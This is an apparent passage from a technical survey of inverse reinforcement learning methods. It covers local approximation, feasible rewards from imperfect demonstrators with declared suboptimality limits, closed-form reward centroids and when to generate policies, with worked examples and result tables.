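Suppose the only action is u and the reward is −(c/2)(u − m)², which peaks at m with steepness c. If the demonstrated action lies 0.1 from the peak, its log-probability is −0.005c + ½ ln c plus a constant, which is largest at c = 100. A flatter peak would make many other actions almost as probable as the demonstrated one, and a steeper peak would make an error of 0.1 too unlikely.

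The method assumes deterministic transitions, a fixed number of steps and features that vary smoothly with the states and actions, but the demonstrations need only be locally optimal. Levine and Koltun give the example of a skilled driver who takes every turn perfectly but follows a poor route. In the inequalities for a full policy set, the better route would count as evidence against the driver's true reward, but the local method does not compare the demonstration with that route.

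In a simulated navigation task with locally optimal demonstrations, the method learned rewards that led to the correct policy. The earlier maximum-entropy method did not, regardless of how many demonstrations it had. The test was demanding because it scored the globally optimal paths under each learned reward from 32 new starting positions. On a simulated arm, increasing the number of joints from two to eight did not noticeably reduce the quality of the learned reward. The earlier method became infeasible above two joints because it divided the states and actions into a grid.

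Human demonstrations of three driving styles gave more mixed results. The learned aggressive driver averaged 158.1 km/h, compared with the human's 158.2. The learned tailgater averaged 97.5 km/h, compared with the human's 115.3. It also never drove just in front of another car, whereas the human did so for 7 seconds.

If the expert is globally optimal, the method does not use that information. Unlike Mehrdad and colleagues' method, it also cannot learn about obstacles far from the demonstrated path.

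### Several imperfect demonstrators

Kim and colleagues ask what the analyst can recover if nobody demonstrates the optimal policy but each demonstrator comes with an upper limit on how far below optimal they are. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, call this limit εₖ for demonstrator k. They multiply occupancy measures by 1 − γ so that they sum to 1, and write dₖ for demonstrator k's. A reward r is feasible if some function v satisfies

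v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ × (the average of v over next states), for every s and a, and

(1 − γ) × (the average of v over starting states) − r·dₖ ≤ εₖ, for every k.

As in Kamoutsi and colleagues' method, the first condition makes v at least as large as the optimal value, so the second limits how far each demonstrator falls short of that value. On the 5×5 grid, the full program has 100 inequalities from the first condition and one from the second for each demonstrator.

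The four-policy example shows how much the declared limits can reveal. Suppose one demonstrator always picks A, another always picks B, and nobody picks E. The weights are nonnegative and sum to 1, so E is always worth 0.6, while A and B are each worth 0.5 under the true weights.

| Declared limit for A and B | Feasible values of w₁ |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | none |
| 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.35 to 0.65 |

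A limit of 0.1 is exactly right and recovers the true weights. A limit of 0.2 gives the same range of weights as watching an optimal expert pick E, and a limit of 0.3 allows weights under which A or B beats E. A limit that is too strict rules out every reward.

This works because the features tie E's reward to those of A and B. If every action had its own separate reward, demonstrations that never included E could not show that E was better. Kim and colleagues' theory uses a separate reward for each state-action pair, so the demonstrators must collectively cover the important actions. They prove two bounds on how suboptimal the truly optimal policy can appear under a feasible reward. One is small when a mixture of demonstrators comes close to the optimal policy. The other can be small even when every demonstrator is poor, if their limits are tight enough and their behaviour varied enough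 to rule out the wrong rewards.

Because constant rewards remain feasible, Kim and colleagues choose the feasible reward that most favours the average demonstrator over a baseline known to be bad, such as choosing actions at random. For a language model, the baseline is the original model. The comparison set therefore contains one policy, and producing it requires no reinforcement learning.

For large problems, neural networks represent r and v. Training maximises the lead over the baseline and penalises violations of the two conditions. But training checks the first condition only at recorded state-action pairs, so a reward can still favour an action that does not appear in the data. An analyst who does not know the declared limits also has to tune them.

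The gridworld test used a 20×20 grid with 20 portals as shortcuts. In one case, the k-th demonstrator knew how to use k portals, and in the other, each demonstrator knew how to use only one. The analyst declared a limit of 0.1 for every demonstrator. The table shows how much the best policy under the learned reward beat the truly optimal policy, averaged over 20 maps. Lower is better.

| Demonstrators' knowledge | Method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
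|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasing | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The case where each demonstrator uses only one portal is more informative, because no demonstrator is optimal. Maximum entropy hardly improves in this case because it tends to reward the demonstrators' most common behavior, and 19 of the 20 ignore the shortcut at any given portal.

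The language-model test used Qwen2.5-1.5B and arithmetic problems that require one to five calls to a set of five tools. Each demonstrator could use one tool correctly and made dummy calls to the others. The trained model had to score a correct answer above an answer with at most one error. Its success rate averaged 70.2 per cent, rising from 63.7 per cent with one demonstrator to 75.2 per cent with all five. The maximum-entropy baseline averaged 32.3 per cent, well below the 50 per cent that a constant reward would get. Kim and colleagues did not train a policy on these scores, so the test does not show whether a model could exploit them.

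### Averaging the rewards that remain

When many reward functions explain the expert's behavior, an analyst can plan for their average instead of choosing one, as Ramachandran and Amir did with the posterior mean. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) derives simple formulas for this average, called the centroid.

The feasible set has no limit, so the average depends on where the analyst cuts it off. Limiting every reward to between −1 and 1 seems neutral, but then some policies are optimal for a larger share of the rewards than others. Lazzati and Metelli instead limit the optimal values and the losses from single wrong actions. This gives every deterministic policy an equal share. For an optimal, deterministic expert, the centroid, after rescaling, is

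- 1 for the expert's action in a state that the expert visits,
- 0 for any other action in such a state,
- 1 divided by the number of actions, for every action in a state that the expert never visits.

The analyst can calculate the centroid from the demonstrations without knowing the transition probabilities. If the expert visits 25 states and each has at least a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a trajectory, 63 trajectories are enough to get the centroid exactly right with 95 per cent probability, provided each trajectory has at least as many steps as the MDP has states. If the expert acts randomly as maximum causal entropy assumes, the centroid is the logarithm of each action's probability, and the expert must be able to reach every state.

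Using the centroid in a new environment takes one planning run, but the centroid contains little information about the expert's goal. In the four-policy example, it gives E a reward of 1 and A, B and D a reward of 0, although D is much worse than A. Lazzati and Metelli also tested the centroid on a 10×10 grid with the direction of every arrow action reversed. The resulting policy tended to replay the expert's actions in the cells the expert had visited. If the expert had pressed "right" to reach a place on the right, the centroid would still reward pressing "right", which now moves the agent left.

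### When to generate policies anyway

The methods differ mainly in what the analyst has to know.

| Method | Transition probabilities | Information about the expert | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step condition | Known for every action | Action in every state | Optimal expert |
| LPAL | Known for every action | Feature expectations | Features of known sign |
| RCAL | Sampled transitions | Recorded actions | Optimal expert, sparse reward |
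| Local approximation | Known and deterministic | Complete trajectories | Locally near-optimal expert |
| Declared limits | Known, or recorded transitions | Behaviour of each demonstrator | Correct limits, good coverage |
| Reward centroid | Needed only for planning | Actions in visited states | Correct model of the expert's choices |

Generating policies is often the only practical option when the analyst has a simulator but cannot list its states or write down its probabilities. The analyst can run a policy in the simulator and measure its features, and Abbeel and Ng's loop requires only this and a reinforcement learning solver.

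It can also produce better policies when the expert is far from optimal, even in problems small enough to solve with a linear program. Syed, Bowling and Schapire tested this in a driving simulator with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. Each of three experts was optimal on one feature and mediocre on the others. The table gives average values over 10,000 random choices of the true weights.

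| Expert | Expert's value | LPAL | MWAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives fast | 8.25 | 8.84 | 9.83 |
| Avoids collisions | 6.32 | 7.26 | 8.76 |
| Stays on the road | 7.49 | 8.12 | 9.74 |

LPAL and MWAL both beat the experts, but MWAL did so by a wider margin. The fast expert drives at top speed, so no policy can beat it on speed, and a policy's smallest lead over the expert on any feature cannot exceed zero. All policies that match the expert's speed and do no worse on the other features are therefore equally good under LPAL's objective. MWAL starts with equal weights on the features, so its best responses also avoid collisions and stay on the road. A second linear program could break LPAL's tie by holding the smallest lead at its maximum and maximising the sum of the leads.

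An analyst who wants a reward has the most reason to generate policies when the data cover few alternatives. RCAL and the neural-network version of the declared-limits method check only recorded transitions, and the local approximation checks only nearby paths. If a violation test on the finished reward finds a distant policy that beats the expert, the analyst can collect transitions along that policy's path and fit the reward again.
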